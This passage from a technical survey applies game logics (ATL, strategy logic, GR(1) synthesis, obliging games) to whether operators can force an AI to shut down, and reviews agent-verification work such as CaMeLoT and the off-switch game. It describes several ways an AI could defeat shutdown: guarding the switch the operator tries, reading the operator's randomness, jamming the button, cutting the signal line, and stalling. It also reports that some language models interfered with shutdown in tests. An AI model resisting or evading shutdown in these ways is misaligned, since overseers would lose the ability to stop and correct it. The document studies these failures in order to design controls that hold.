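The AI must be unable to learn the result of the toss before choosing. De Alfaro and colleagues stress that the players' choices must be statistically independent, so that no information passes between them within a round. An AI that can read the operator's random number generator effectively moves second and can prevent shutdown forever.

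Randomness also shows that "the AI cannot prevent it" can be true even when the operator is very unlikely to succeed. In a one-round version of the game, the best the operator can guarantee is a probability of 1/2. If the AI instead secretly sets a shutdown code between 1 and 1,000 and the operator has one attempt to enter it, no deterministic AI strategy prevents shutdown, because for every code there is an operator strategy that enters it. But if the AI picks the code at random, the operator succeeds with probability 1/1,000. Adding more codes can make this probability as small as we like, and there is still no deterministic AI strategy that prevents shutdown.

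### Sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning

De Alfaro and colleagues extend the distinction between sure, almost-sure and limit-sure reaching to games in which both players may use random strategies. A player wins surely or almost surely if a single strategy reaches the target in that sense whatever the opponent does. A player wins limit-surely if, for every ε > 0, some strategy reaches the target with probability at least 1 − ε whatever the opponent does.

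The coin-tossing operator wins almost surely but not surely, because the tosses could select the guarded switch every time. ATL's quantifier requires sure winning, so the ATL formula is false even though the operator would nearly always succeed within a few minutes.

To illustrate limit-sure winning, de Alfaro and colleagues use a game in which a player hides behind a hill while an opponent waits with a single snowball. In a shutdown version, the AI has a jammer that works only once. In each round the operator presses the stop button or waits, while the AI fires the jammer or holds it back.

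| | AI holds back | AI fires |
|---|---|---|
| Operator waits | run | jammer spent |
| Operator presses | stopped | button destroyed |

Once the jammer is used up, the operator can press safely. The operator's only risk is pressing in the same round that the AI fires it.

Suppose the operator presses with a small probability p in each round. If the AI fires in some round, the chance that the operator presses in that same round is at most p. If the AI never fires, the operator eventually presses and the system stops. So the operator succeeds with probability at least 1 − p. But no operator strategy succeeds with probability 1 against every AI strategy, because the AI can fire in a round when the operator might press for the first time, or hold back forever if there is no such round.

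The more certain the operator wants to be of success, the longer the delay may be. With p = 0.01, success is at least 99% likely, but if the AI holds back, the operator takes 100 rounds on average to press. With p = 0.001, success is at least 99.9% likely and the average is 1,000 rounds. In general, de Alfaro and colleagues show that a player who can win surely can do so within a fixed number of rounds, and one who can win almost surely can keep the expected number of rounds finite. A player who can win only limit-surely can guarantee neither. An AI that could do serious damage while the operator waits is therefore not usefully under control, even if the probability of eventually stopping it is close to 1.

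In simpler finite models, some of the three notions coincide:

| Finite model | What coincides |
|---|---|
| parties take turns, no chance | all three |
| parties take turns, with chance | almost-sure and limit-sure |
| simultaneous moves | nothing in general |

The relay with a noisy line belongs in the second row. The backup battery allowed only limit-sure shutdown even though it had no simultaneous moves, but it needed an infinite model. The first row means that tossing coins can't help an operator in the original four-state example. If the operator can't enforce stopping there, the AI can reduce the probability of stopping to 0.

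It takes linear time to compute the states from which a player surely wins, and quadratic time for the other two notions of winning. The algorithms don't need exact probabilities, only whether each one is 0, 1 or in between. An engineer whose ATL check fails on a model with simultaneous moves can therefore find out with little computation whether a randomised operator would do better.

### A strategy that the operator cannot identify

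Hidden information can make the two claims differ even when the parties take turns. Suppose the AI first guards one of two switches and the operator then picks one. An operator who can see which switch is guarded wins by picking the other, but one who can't see faces the same problem as in the two-switch game.

So far, a strategy could depend on every detail of the state. An AI might have two stop buttons, A and B. Before the AI starts, a contractor connects one of them and wires the other to a lockout that makes shutdown impossible. The system then enters state *live A* or *live B*, and the operator can't tell which. In ordinary ATL, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped is true in both states, because "press whichever button is live" counts as a strategy.

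A uniform strategy must prescribe the same move after any two histories that look alike to the player. In *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, Dima and Ţiplea (2011) define two histories as looking alike if they have the same length and the player cannot distinguish their states at any position. The operator's first move must therefore be the same in *live A* and *live B*.

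Uniformity alone may not be enough. In *live A*, "press A" is a uniform strategy that works, but the operator doesn't know it is the right one. *Comparing variants of strategic ability* (Bulling and Jamroga, 2013) distinguishes between agents having a way to enforce a goal "objectively" and being able to find the right strategy on their own. The second, stricter notion requires one uniform strategy that works from every state the operator considers possible. The operator has no such strategy, because pressing A fails in one state and pressing B fails in the other. Shutdown instructions should meet the stricter requirement, because they have to specify which button to press.

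If a wrong press did nothing, the operator could press A and then B. The operator would need memory to do this, because nothing visible changes after the first press, and a memoryless operator would press the same button forever.

Hidden information also makes the backward search unreliable. Starting from *stopped*, the search adds *live A* and *live B*, since each has a move to *stopped*. It then adds the state in which the contractor chooses the wiring, since both of its successors are in the set. By this method, the operator can enforce stopping from the beginning. But any uniform strategy presses one particular button first, and the contractor can connect the other. The search wrongly combines moves that work in individual states into a strategy that the operator can't follow. According to Bulling and Jamroga, the equivalences behind such step-by-step methods can fail under other assumptions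 about strategies.

The rule that E is the quantifier for the coalition of everyone can fail too, as Jamroga and Murano note. EF stopped is true in *live A*, because a path to *stopped* exists. Suppose the operator, the contractor and the AI now all want the AI to stop, but the model contains no way for the others to tell the operator which button is live. Under the stricter notion, even the coalition of all three can't enforce stopping. EF stopped is then weaker than full cooperation, because its witness path may depend on a choice that a willing operator could make only by luck. (A is still the quantifier for the empty coalition.)

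### Two operators with different screens

Checking what a single player with incomplete information can enforce is possible but takes a lot of computation. Alur and colleagues prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete for turn-based games, even for one fixed formula. They also require that the coalition be able to observe whether it has reached its goal, so the operator in such a model would need to be able to see whether the AI has stopped.

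No algorithm can decide the question for all models when two or more players cooperate but see different things and remember everything they have seen. Alur and colleagues announced this based on an unpublished result by Yannakakis, and Dima and Ţiplea later published a formal proof.

The proof turns a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer, into a game for three players. Players 1 and 2 are partners who try to keep the system in states labelled "ok" forever, against player 3. Player 3's choices make the computation tree branch, and alternate levels of the tree represent the machine's tape at successive steps. Neither partner can see which cell of the tape a branch represents. When the machine's head moves from one cell to the next, one partner has to make a particular move on the branch for the first cell. A neighbouring branch looks the same to that partner, so they must make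 the same move there, which carries the information across. The other partner then passes it on to the next cell in the same way. The partners can stay in "ok" states forever if and only if the machine never halts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts, so none can decide who wins these games.

Two operators may have to act together to shut the AI down without sharing what they see, for example if one watches the AI's outputs and the other watches the power supply. An engineer can't rely on a model checker to settle every such case, but could still prove that a particular pair of operators has a strategy. "Decidability results for ATL* with imperfect information and perfect recall" (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that model checking is decidable for games with hierarchical observation, in which the players can be ranked so that each sees everything that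 the players below them see. Giving one operator a copy of the other's screen would create such a ranking.

### Giving strategies names

ATL bundles the choice of a strategy and its use into one quantifier. Strategy logic, in the version by Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, separates them. A formula first introduces strategies as variables and then binds each player to one of them. With ∃x for "there is a strategy x", ∀y for "for all strategies y" and (operator, x) for "the operator follows x", the two claims about shutdown become:

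- The operator can enforce it: ∃x ∀y (operator, x)(AI, y) F stopped
- The AI cannot prevent it: ∀y ∃x (operator, x)(AI, y) F stopped

In the two-switch game, the first formula is false and the second is true. The operator in the second formula doesn't need to know the AI's entire plan. Mogavero and colleagues show that when a formula has a single goal, as these do, what x prescribes after any given history needs to depend only on what y prescribes after that same history. To beat the AI, the operator therefore needs to know only which switch the AI is guarding in the current round, but the operator doesn't know this when both move at once.

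Names also make it possible to use one strategy twice. To require that two operators on different shifts can work from the same instructions, an engineer can bind both to x. A single AI strategy can also appear in two goals:

∃y (∃x (operator, x)(AI, y) F stopped ∧ ∃z (operator, z)(AI, y) G ¬stopped)

This means the AI has a single strategy that leaves the operator free either to stop the AI or to keep it running. In the original example with a reliable line, "always comply" is such a strategy. The formula expresses what ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped could not, because y stays in force in both halves. It shows only that the AI has such a strategy, not that the AI will choose it.

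Model checking formulas with one goal at a time is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for ATL*. The extra expressive power of the full logic makes model checking much harder. The time needed grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials as the formula gets longer, and each further alternation between ∃ and ∀ adds to the difficulty. For a fixed formula, however, the time is polynomial in the size of the model.

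## Assumptions between full cooperation and full opposition

The main objection to requiring ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped is that hardly any physical system can guarantee anything under the worst possible conditions. A network can lose every packet, and a relay's contacts can weld shut. With the relay and an ordinary noisy line, the operator alone couldn't guarantee a stop, even though the AI had no choice left to make. If the requirement fails for both obedient and defiant AIs, engineers learn nothing about the AI from the failure.

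Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, call full opposition "prohibitively conservative" for most applications. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that has to keep visiting every room. A hostile environment would open each door while the robot is far away and close it as the robot arrives, so no robot could do the job. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, complain that programs that generate a controller from a specification return only the word "unrealizable" when no controller can handle the worst case, even if one would succeed in most other cases.

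### Assumptions with owners

The usual approach is to write down what each party may assume about the others. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), and a component fulfils it if G holds whenever A does. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, write such contracts for a car with automatic emergency braking. The supervisor assumes that the road is clear infinitely often and guarantees that it will infinitely often command the car to move. The contract for the vehicle's response uses this guarantee as its assumption.

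The contracts for a stop button could be:

| Party | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| operator | nothing | keeps pressing until the AI stops |
| line | the operator keeps pressing | keeps delivering signals until the AI stops |
| AI | signals keep arriving until it stops | stops |

If the AI never stops, some party has failed to keep a commitment, and the table shows whose commitments to check. The AI is required to comply, whereas a fairness assumption toward complying would assume that it does.

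Assumptions need careful wording. Narter and colleagues adapted their example from a model that assumed the road is infinitely often free of urgent hazards and infinitely often free of warnings. Both assumptions hold even if hazards and warnings alternate forever, but then the car could never move. Their version instead assumes moments when the road is free of both.

Many such contracts fit a format called generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). Its core is the formula

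(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ)

In a GR(1) specification, if the environment makes each of the conditions a₁ to aₘ true infinitely often, the system must do the same for g₁ to gₙ. The environment is everything except the system under design, so if that system is the AI, the environment includes both the operator and the line. The full format adds clauses about the initial state and single steps. GR(1) is popular because a program can generate a controller in time that grows with the square of the number of states, while the same task for arbitrary linear-time formulas is 2EXPTIME-complete.

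*Spectra* (Maoz and Ringert, 2019) presents a language for these specifications in which every variable belongs to either the system or the environment. The paper uses it to specify a Lego forklift with an emergency button. The button belongs to the environment, and the system guarantees that the wheels and the fork stay still while someone is pressing it. An early version of the specification did not forbid lifting cargo when the forklift was already loaded. The generated controller did so and destroyed the lifting mechanism.

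### An AI that cuts the line

Implications leave a much larger gap, because a system can satisfy one by making its left side false, as the controller that disables the stop button does. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players gets injured, and then injures one.

Suppose that the AI in the stop-button example can cut the line. It gets a turn in a new state, *working*, which is reached when the operator waits or when the AI ignores a signal.

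| State | Who decides | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| run | operator | press (to *sent*), wait (to *working*) |
| sent | line | deliver (to *received*), lose the signal (to *run*) |
| received | AI | comply (to *stopped*), ignore (to *working*) |
| working | AI | carry on (to *run*), cut the line (to *cut*) |
| cut | nobody | none |
| stopped | nobody | none |

The AI's contract becomes

GF(received ∨ stopped) → GF stopped

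The left side mentions *stopped* because no signals arrive after the AI has stopped. The AI cannot leave *stopped*, so the right side means that the AI eventually stops.

An AI that ignores every signal and never touches the line violates this formula, because signals can keep arriving while it keeps running. But if the AI ignores the first signal and then cuts the line, the formula is true. No more signals can arrive, so the assumption that they keep arriving is false and the AI no longer has to stop. That assumption can hold only if the AI leaves the line alone.

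A deadline only partly solves the problem. Bloem and colleagues describe a stricter reading of GR(1), in which the system must keep its step-by-step guarantees as long as the environment keeps its step-by-step assumptions. If the guarantee is that the AI stops in the step after a signal arrives, an AI that ignores a signal breaks the guarantee before it can cut the line. But an AI that complies with every signal and cuts the line whenever the operator waits never misses the deadline.

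Existing tools generate controllers that cheat in this way. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) tested a tool called slugs on a six-cell maze shared by two robots. The controlled robot must keep visiting two of the corners, on the assumption that the other robot keeps visiting the other two. In the resulting strategy, the controlled robot moves into one of the other robot's corners and stays there forever, blocking the other robot from visiting it. The standard algorithm also returned a blocking strategy for all four larger mazes.

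### Keeping the assumption achievable

Majumdar and colleagues add a second condition to the implication. Whatever has happened so far, the environment must still be able to meet its assumptions while the system follows its strategy. They note that this condition has the form AG EF. In the example, it is AG EF(received ∨ stopped), evaluated after the AI's rule has fixed its moves.

| The AI's rule | Implication | Assumption always achievable |
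|---|---|---|
| comply with every signal, never cut | true | yes |
| ignore every signal, never cut | false | yes |
| ignore the first signal, then cut | true | no |
| comply with every signal, but cut when the operator waits | true | no |
| ignore a million signals, then comply, never cut | true | yes |

Together, the two conditions imply AG EF stopped, because from every reachable state some continuation meets the assumption, and the AI stops on that continuation. The AI's rule settles all of its moves, so only the operator and the line make choices that satisfy the existential quantifier. The claim therefore relies on their help and on the AI following its rule, but not on the AI choosing to help. Engineers who generate a controller know its rule, but a company that trains an AI would need other evidence of how it behaves.

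To find suitable strategies, Majumdar and colleagues add one more backward search to the usual algorithm. This search adds a state only if at least one of its successors is already in the set, no matter who chooses that successor, and the system can prevent the environment from leaving the states still under consideration. The condition combines the rule for EF with the rule for a game against an opponent. The number of search steps still grows with the square of the number of states.

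In practice, the new algorithm was about ten times slower on the mazes and produced larger controllers. For the maze of six cells, the old algorithm's blocking strategy had 10 states and the new algorithm's cooperative strategy had 46. For a maze with 20 rows, the numbers were 64 and 5,799. When the researchers changed the small maze so that blocking was impossible, the old and new algorithms produced controllers with 35 and 50 states. Much of the original difference therefore arose because cheating is simple, which means that a preference for small controllers would favour cheating.

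The last row of the table shows that neither condition limits how long the AI may delay. Majumdar and Schmuck (2020), in *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game*, find the same in a small example from supervisory control. For every n, some acceptable supervisor allows an unhelpful detour n times, but none allows it without limit. Similarly, the AI may ignore any fixed number of signals, and an engineer who finds this unacceptable has to add a deadline.

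A more serious problem is that the environment may be unable to use the opportunity the system leaves open. Suppose a technician can repair a cut line, returning the system to *run*. An AI that complies with every signal but cuts the line whenever the operator waits would then meet both conditions, because the operator could press immediately after each repair. But an operator who always hears about the repair one step late will never get a signal through. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a "maximally flexible" environment. In their maze, the other robot might have to recharge its battery before moving on, and a strategy that leaves only the direct route open would then block it.

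The engineer can fix this by adding the delay to the model. If the AI gets a turn between the repair and the operator's next move, then after the first cut no signal can arrive under this rule, and the rule fails the check.

It is also possible to test the assumption before generating any controller. Bloem and colleagues describe a guideline under which the environment must be able to meet its assumptions whatever the system does. In the notation of ATL, this is

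⟨⟨operator, line⟩⟩GF(received ∨ stopped)

It is false in the example without repairs, because the AI can ignore a signal and cut the line. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) also avoids the problem by how it defines an environment assumption. Bloem and colleagues consider the guideline rather strong, but its strength seems to be an advantage for a stop button. If the test fails, the AI can interfere with the signal, and engineers may be able to prevent this, for example by moving the cable out of the AI's reach.

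### Goals that must stay reachable with help

Chatterjee, Horn and Löding generalised this idea in 2010 with obliging games, which have a strong goal and a weak goal. As Hausmann and Piterman (2024), in *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games*, define it, a player wins "graciously" with a strategy if:

- every run that follows the strategy meets the strong goal, whatever the opponent does;
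- every finite run that follows the strategy has a continuation that also follows it and meets the weak goal.

The opponent decides whether the game takes that continuation. If the strong goal is the GR(1) implication and the weak goal is its assumption, a gracious strategy is the same as an environmentally friendly one.

Majumdar and Schmuck explain how to turn an obliging game into an ordinary one. At any point, the machine under control may hand all its future choices to the controller, which must then produce a run that meets both goals. Before the handover, the controller plays against an opponent. Afterwards, it chooses everyone's moves, so it only has to find one such path, as with the quantifier E.

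Hausmann and Piterman use larger steps, in which the player proposes an entire infinite run that meets both goals. The opponent can follow the run forever or leave it at any point where the opponent has a move. If the opponent leaves, the player must propose another run from there. In *run*, a compliant AI could propose that the operator presses, the line delivers and the AI stops. If the line loses the signal instead, the AI makes the same proposal again. If an AI has cut the line for good, it has no such run to propose. They use this method to show that the memory a gracious strategy needs grows only linearly with the size of the weak goal, whereas earlier bounds were generally exponential.

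The definition doesn't mention an AI, and the weak goal may rely on help from anyone except the player. If the player is the AI's controller, the helpers are the operator and the line. If the player is instead the operator in the original four-state example, the strong goal is that the AI never stops without a press, and the weak goal is that it stops. The operator wins graciously by always pressing, because the AI could still comply. This result is no better than AG EF stopped, since it is consistent with an AI that ignores every signal.

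To exclude the AI's help in an obliging game, the engineer therefore has to make the AI the player, because a strategy fixes the player's choices. In module checking, the AI had to be on the environment's side instead, because module checking leaves the system's choices open.

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) arranges different mixtures of cooperation and opposition in a hierarchy of levels, including some at which the system cannot enforce its guarantees. According to Majumdar and colleagues, its method first looks for a system that enforces both the assumptions and the guarantees, and relaxes this requirement if none exists. Their own condition corresponds to one of the levels.

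### When some assumptions fail

Even if a GR(1) system never prevents its environment from meeting the assumptions, it can stop pursuing its guarantees once any assumption fails for good, because the implication is then true whatever the system does. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes will arrive at once. When too many arrive, a controller that only satisfies the implication might stop serving planes altogether. Similarly, a console that has to stop AIs in three data centres might assume that all three links keep working. If one link fails permanently, the console could leave the AIs in the other two data centres running without violating its specification.

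Krishna and colleagues address this with strategies that adapt to which assumptions hold. Before the system runs, their algorithm computes one strategy for every subset of the assumptions, so three links require eight strategies. Each strategy achieves as many guarantees as possible when only its subset holds. It must also leave the environment able to meet all the assumptions, in case a link that seems dead starts working again.

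As with fairness, no finite observation can settle whether an assumption holds, so a monitor estimates this for each assumption as a number between 0 and 1 while the system runs. At each step, the controller picks a strategy from the library at random, with probabilities based on these estimates. Krishna and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the controller eventually settles on the strategy for the assumptions that hold. In their tests this took a few hundred steps. Computing the library takes exponential time in the number of assumptions and guarantees, compared with doubly exponential time for a direct combination of earlier methods.

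The proof assumes that the environment is not adversarial. Which assumptions the environment meets must not depend on the controller's strategy, as long as that strategy leaves the environment able to meet them all. The gaps between the environment's recurring events must also be bounded. These conditions are plausible for three network links, but not for an AI that resists shutdown. Krishna and colleagues explicitly exclude an opponent in a coin-matching game who always shows the opposite side to the player's. An AI that sees which off switch the operator is about to try and guards that one behaves like this opponent.

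The algorithm compares sets of guarantees only by their size, so if an assumption fails, it may select a strategy that keeps two minor guarantees over one that keeps only the shutdown guarantee. A few hundred steps may also be too slow in an emergency, so the console would have to test its links regularly beforehand.

When the remaining assumptions are too weak to guarantee anything, the controller can prompt a person to take over. Bloem and colleagues describe a method for partly autonomous cars and planes that computes how the environment could make the controller fail. If events start to follow that course, the controller alerts the human operator at least a set number of steps before a failure could occur. A console could similarly warn its operators when the pattern of lost signals matches one that would prevent shutdown, while they still have time to reach the circuit breaker.

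## Who owns the stopping move in current formal work on AI

A warning helps operators only if they can then stop the AI themselves. Researchers have begun to apply formal methods to AI agents, and several of their results concern stopping. In most of these results, the stopping move belongs to the agent or to software around it, and the models leave out operators.

### Path quantifiers in a survey of agent verification

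*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for agents built on large language models. Thirteen of the studies rely on temporal logic, more than on any other formal method. The survey describes EF as expressing reachability and AG as expressing universal invariants. This description is correct, but it does not specify whose choices lead to the reachable state.

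The omission matters because some studies model the AI's possible outputs as branches. AgentVerify, one of the systems in the survey, does this by placing the language model inside a finite-state machine as a nondeterministic oracle. EF stopped then holds if the language model outputs "stop" on a single branch, and a language model can produce almost any text. An engineer who checked AG EF stopped on such a machine would be relying on the AI to produce that output.

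Dantas and colleagues do name ATL as the remedy when they discuss systems with several agents, because reasoning about what a coalition can force requires it. They note that neither of the two multi-agent verification studies in their review uses it. One study is AgentVerify, and the other checks linear-time formulas on a single automaton that combines all the robots in a factory.

They also warn that ATL model checking becomes undecidable when agents remember everything but cannot observe one another's state, which they consider the realistic case for language-model agents. This is less of a problem for shutdown, because the usual question there is what one operator can enforce, not what a coalition with divided information can.

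Someone also has to translate the requirement into a formula. "The operator can always stop the agent" could become AG EF stopped, AG(sent → AF stopped) or AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped, all of which are well formed. In one study that the survey cites, translations into linear-time logic had the right meaning 44.4% of the time, or 86.11% when a user could resolve ambiguities. Dantas and colleagues suggest comparing two candidate translations by searching for a model that satisfies one but not the other. The four-state example is such a model for AG EF stopped and AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped. Showing it to whoever wrote the requirement would raise the question of whether the AI's compliance should count.

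### Plans that CaMeLoT checks before they run

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies CTL to the plans that agents write. It extends CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. In CaMeL, one language model writes a plan as a program in restricted Python, a second model without access to tools reads untrusted text, and an interpreter runs the program. CaMeLoT translates the program into a finite-state machine and gives it to a model checker before the interpreter calls any tool. If the plan violates a policy, the first model receives a description of the violating path and tries again.

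CaMeLoT can also derive requirements from the user's request, using ten templates. Four of them show the choice of quantifier clearly:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| some execution reaches *a* | EF call_a |
| every execution reaches *a* | AF call_a |
| after *a*, *b* remains possible | AG(call_a → EF call_b) |
| after *a*, *b* eventually follows | AG(call_a → AF call_b) |

Suppose a user asks a banking agent to check recent transactions and to change the password if anything looks suspicious. CaMeLoT produces a requirement of the third kind: after the agent has fetched the transactions, a password change must remain possible. EF is a sensible choice here, since a correct plan should not change the password every time. (Nikolaou and colleagues remark that linear-time logic would have been enough for the examples in their paper. This requirement is an exception, for the same reason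 that no linear-time formula expresses AG EF stopped.)

However, the tool omits the conditions on branches and loops, treating each branch or loop as a free choice. Nikolaou and colleagues accept that this may block some safe plans but point out that it preserves potential violations. That is true for policies about all paths, but under an EF policy the check can pass a plan that should fail. If a plan changes the password only under a condition that can never be true, the model still contains a path to the change, and the plan passes because the check treats a may-transition as a must-transition.

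None of the policies concerns an operator who wants to stop the agent. The closest one covers an agent that responds to security alerts, and it requires human approval before the agent isolates a computer, blocks an address or disables an account. The formula checks only that the agent has already called the tool that requests approval. In the example of a safe plan, the agent requests approval and then isolates the computer, with no step that depends on the answer. Unless the approval tool blocks the plan until somebody agrees, a human's refusal has no effect.

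Another policy, AF done, requires every execution to finish. Taken literally, it fails for any plan with a loop, because the loop can continue forever in the model, so an engineer would need to bound the loop or add a fairness assumption. Once AF done has been proved, and if every tool call returns, the plan finishes without the AI's cooperation, because the interpreter runs the checked program. But the plan stops when it reaches its end, not when an operator chooses.

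Adding an interrupt from every state to *stopped* would not help either, because AG EF stopped would then be true of every plan. Whether an operator can interrupt a plan depends on the interpreter, so an engineer would have to verify the interpreter.

### HALT among the permitted actions

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) puts a filter between an agent and its tools. The filter represents the current situation as a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. Each combination of facts has a list of permitted actions, and the filter executes a proposed action only if it is on that list. Every list includes HALT, which hands control to a human and ends the episode.

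The aim is to limit the probability of irreversible harm, such as deleting a database, within a fixed number of steps T. The engineers use logs to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each next state, with a margin of error. They then calculate the risk backwards from the last step. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. With k steps left, the risk in a state is the highest that any permitted action could produce, given the risks with k − 1 steps left and the worst-case probabilities within the margin. If the risk at the start is at most ε, then with a chosen level of confidence in the logs, no agent behind the filter causes such harm with probability above ε.

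This bound covers agents that try to do harm, so it does not depend on the AI's cooperation. In one experiment, an open model with 7 billion parameters was given an injected instruction to delete production logs and send them out. Without the filter, the attack succeeded in 31 of the 39 episodes that contained it. With the filter, none of the seven agents tested did anything unsafe in 1,050 episodes in total.

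Baheri and Wei summarise one of their assumptions as "stopping is always possible". In their model, HALT leads with certainty to a safe final state from every state where no harm has yet occurred. EF stopped therefore holds in all of those states, with a one-step witness path.

Either the agent or the filter can take that step. The agent may choose HALT at any time, but the filter chooses it only in response to forbidden proposals, immediately in one version and after four consecutive refusals in another. The human receives control after a HALT but cannot cause one. An agent that proposes only permitted actions can therefore run forever, and the certificate still holds.

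In the experiment with language models, the test software ends each episode after ten executed calls. Since the fourth consecutive refusal leads to HALT, at most three refusals can precede each executed call. An episode therefore ends after at most 40 proposals, whatever the agent proposes. This is a stronger guarantee than EF stopped, but it comes from a counter, and an operator who wants to stop the agent on the second call has to wait for the episode to end.

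The model also leaves out stops that come after irreversible harm. Once the agent has caused such harm, no action, including HALT, leads to another state, so AG EF stopped is false if the agent can reach a harm state. This simplification is reasonable for calculating the risk of a first accident, but an operator whose agent has just deleted one database would still want to stop it before it deletes another.

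A small change would give the operator a stopping move. Baheri and Wei note that a filter whose lists contain only HALT is always safe, though useless for getting work done. An operator's button could switch the filter to those lists, and the filter could execute HALT without waiting for the agent's next proposal. The certificate would still hold, because HALT was already permitted everywhere. The operator could then enforce stopping from any state in which no harm has occurred, as long as the button and the filter are outside the agent's control and HALT works as the model assumes.

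### An AI with the goal of being shut down

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes giving the shutdown button to the AI. The AI's primary goal would be to get itself shut down, and useful work would be its secondary goal. It would run inside two nested sandboxes, with the button between them. Developers would make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one just weak enough that any capability they would find worrying lets the AI break out and press the button.

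For example, they could set up a public website where a single visit shuts the AI down. An AI that acquired unrestricted access to the web could then immediately achieve its main goal of being shut down. An AI without dangerous abilities would be unable to shut itself down and would do its work instead.

Conitzer also gives an informal theorem, which describes an AI by a list of numbers, one for each capability. The theorem is that people will never create an AI with a dangerous list *c*. It assumes that for every such *c* there is a list *a*, lower in every capability, for which four things hold:

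- (a) Any AI with capabilities of at least *a* can break out of the inner sandbox.
- (b) Developers will at some point test an AI with capabilities *b* between *a* and *c*, and finish evaluating it before they try a stronger one.
- (c) That AI will immediately break out and press the button.
- (d) The developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AIs.

The proof is by contradiction. If developers had created an AI with capabilities *c*, they would have tested the weaker AI first, by (b). It could have broken out, by (a), and would have pressed the button, by (c). The developers would then have stopped, by (d), and never reached *c*.

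Assumption (a) makes ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F stopped true, and (c) adds that the AI uses this ability. The theorem therefore assumes that the AI cooperates, and nobody else can make up for it if the AI doesn't. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and presents the theorem mainly as a way to see what could go wrong. For example, an AI previously trained to complete every objective might delay shutdown until it had finished its secondary task. Another might first help similar AIs shut down, reasoning that they would probably do the same for it.

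Assumption (d) depends on what people do after the AI has shut itself down. Its developers could strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, and competition might push them to do so repeatedly.

An AI that owns the button can also stop when people need it to continue. Conitzer imagines this happening to a society that has come to depend on a powerful AI, which one day finds its way out of the inner sandbox. In ATL terms, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ¬stopped is false. The operator cannot guarantee that the AI keeps running, which is one half of control, even though the AI does what its designers intended. To make this less likely, Conitzer suggests puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves. Conitzer intends the proposal as a failsafe that developers can add to other safety measures, so the operator could still have a separate switch.

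### An AI that leaves the switch to people

In older work, people hold the switch, and the question is whether an AI would let them use it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot wants what the person wants but is unsure what that is. Its cooperation follows from that aim and that uncertainty, not from a separate assumption.

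Suppose the robot assigns a 0.6 chance to its action being worth 1 to the person and a 0.4 chance to its being worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 on average. The robot therefore chooses to wait.

If the person judges wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e, or 0.6 − e. The robot now waits only if e is below 0.4. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good will wait only if the person's error rate is below 1%. The more confident the robot is, the more accurate the person's judgement has to be for it to wait.

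Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) formalises a related requirement that an AI follow an overseer's shutdown instructions without improperly influencing the overseer. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Neth responds to the off-switch game by arguing that an AI might not value learning what people want, or might not be certain to learn it by waiting. Conitzer adds that the whole approach needs people who can tell when an AI should be shut down and who will act on that judgement, even when they would rather keep enjoying the benefits.

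In all this work, the person has the switch, but the AI can decide whether it stays usable. The robot in the off-switch game could act at once, so ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped is false at the start of the game even when the robot prefers to wait. The game's result is a prediction about which strategy the AI will choose, and its accuracy depends on how accurate the model of the AI's aims is.

In an early experiment that Conitzer cites, agents trained to seek novelty learned to avoid dying in games, although death only sent them back to the beginning. In published tests, some language models complied with shutdown instructions, while others sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even after being told to allow shutdown.

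### Interruptibility as a strategic formula

AI policy documents have started to list interruptibility among the basic requirements for agents. In a typical definition, the people operating an agent must be able to pause it, redirect it, stop it and undo what it has done, safely and at any time, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. Unlike EF stopped, this names the party who must have the ability. The part about stopping becomes

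AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped

where "at any time" corresponds to AG. None of the models above meets this requirement as published. CaMeLoT's plans and the filter's model include no operator who can act, Conitzer's button belongs to the AI, and the robot in the off-switch game can act before the person decides.

If the model includes every way in which the AI could tamper with the switch, the formula already covers tampering that works, because the operator's strategy has to succeed whatever the AI does. A separate ban on tampering, AG ¬tampered, is a different requirement:

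| System | AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped | AG ¬tampered |
|---|---|---|
| the AI can ignore the signal but cannot touch the button | false | true |
| the AI can disable one of two switches, and the other always works | true | false |
| a reliable line and a relay, both out of the AI's reach, with a button that always works | true | true |

An engineer has good reason to require both. The second system is still under control, but the AI has removed the backup, so the operator could not shut the system down if the other switch failed. Policy guidance often asks developers to put shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning and control, like the relay in the third system.

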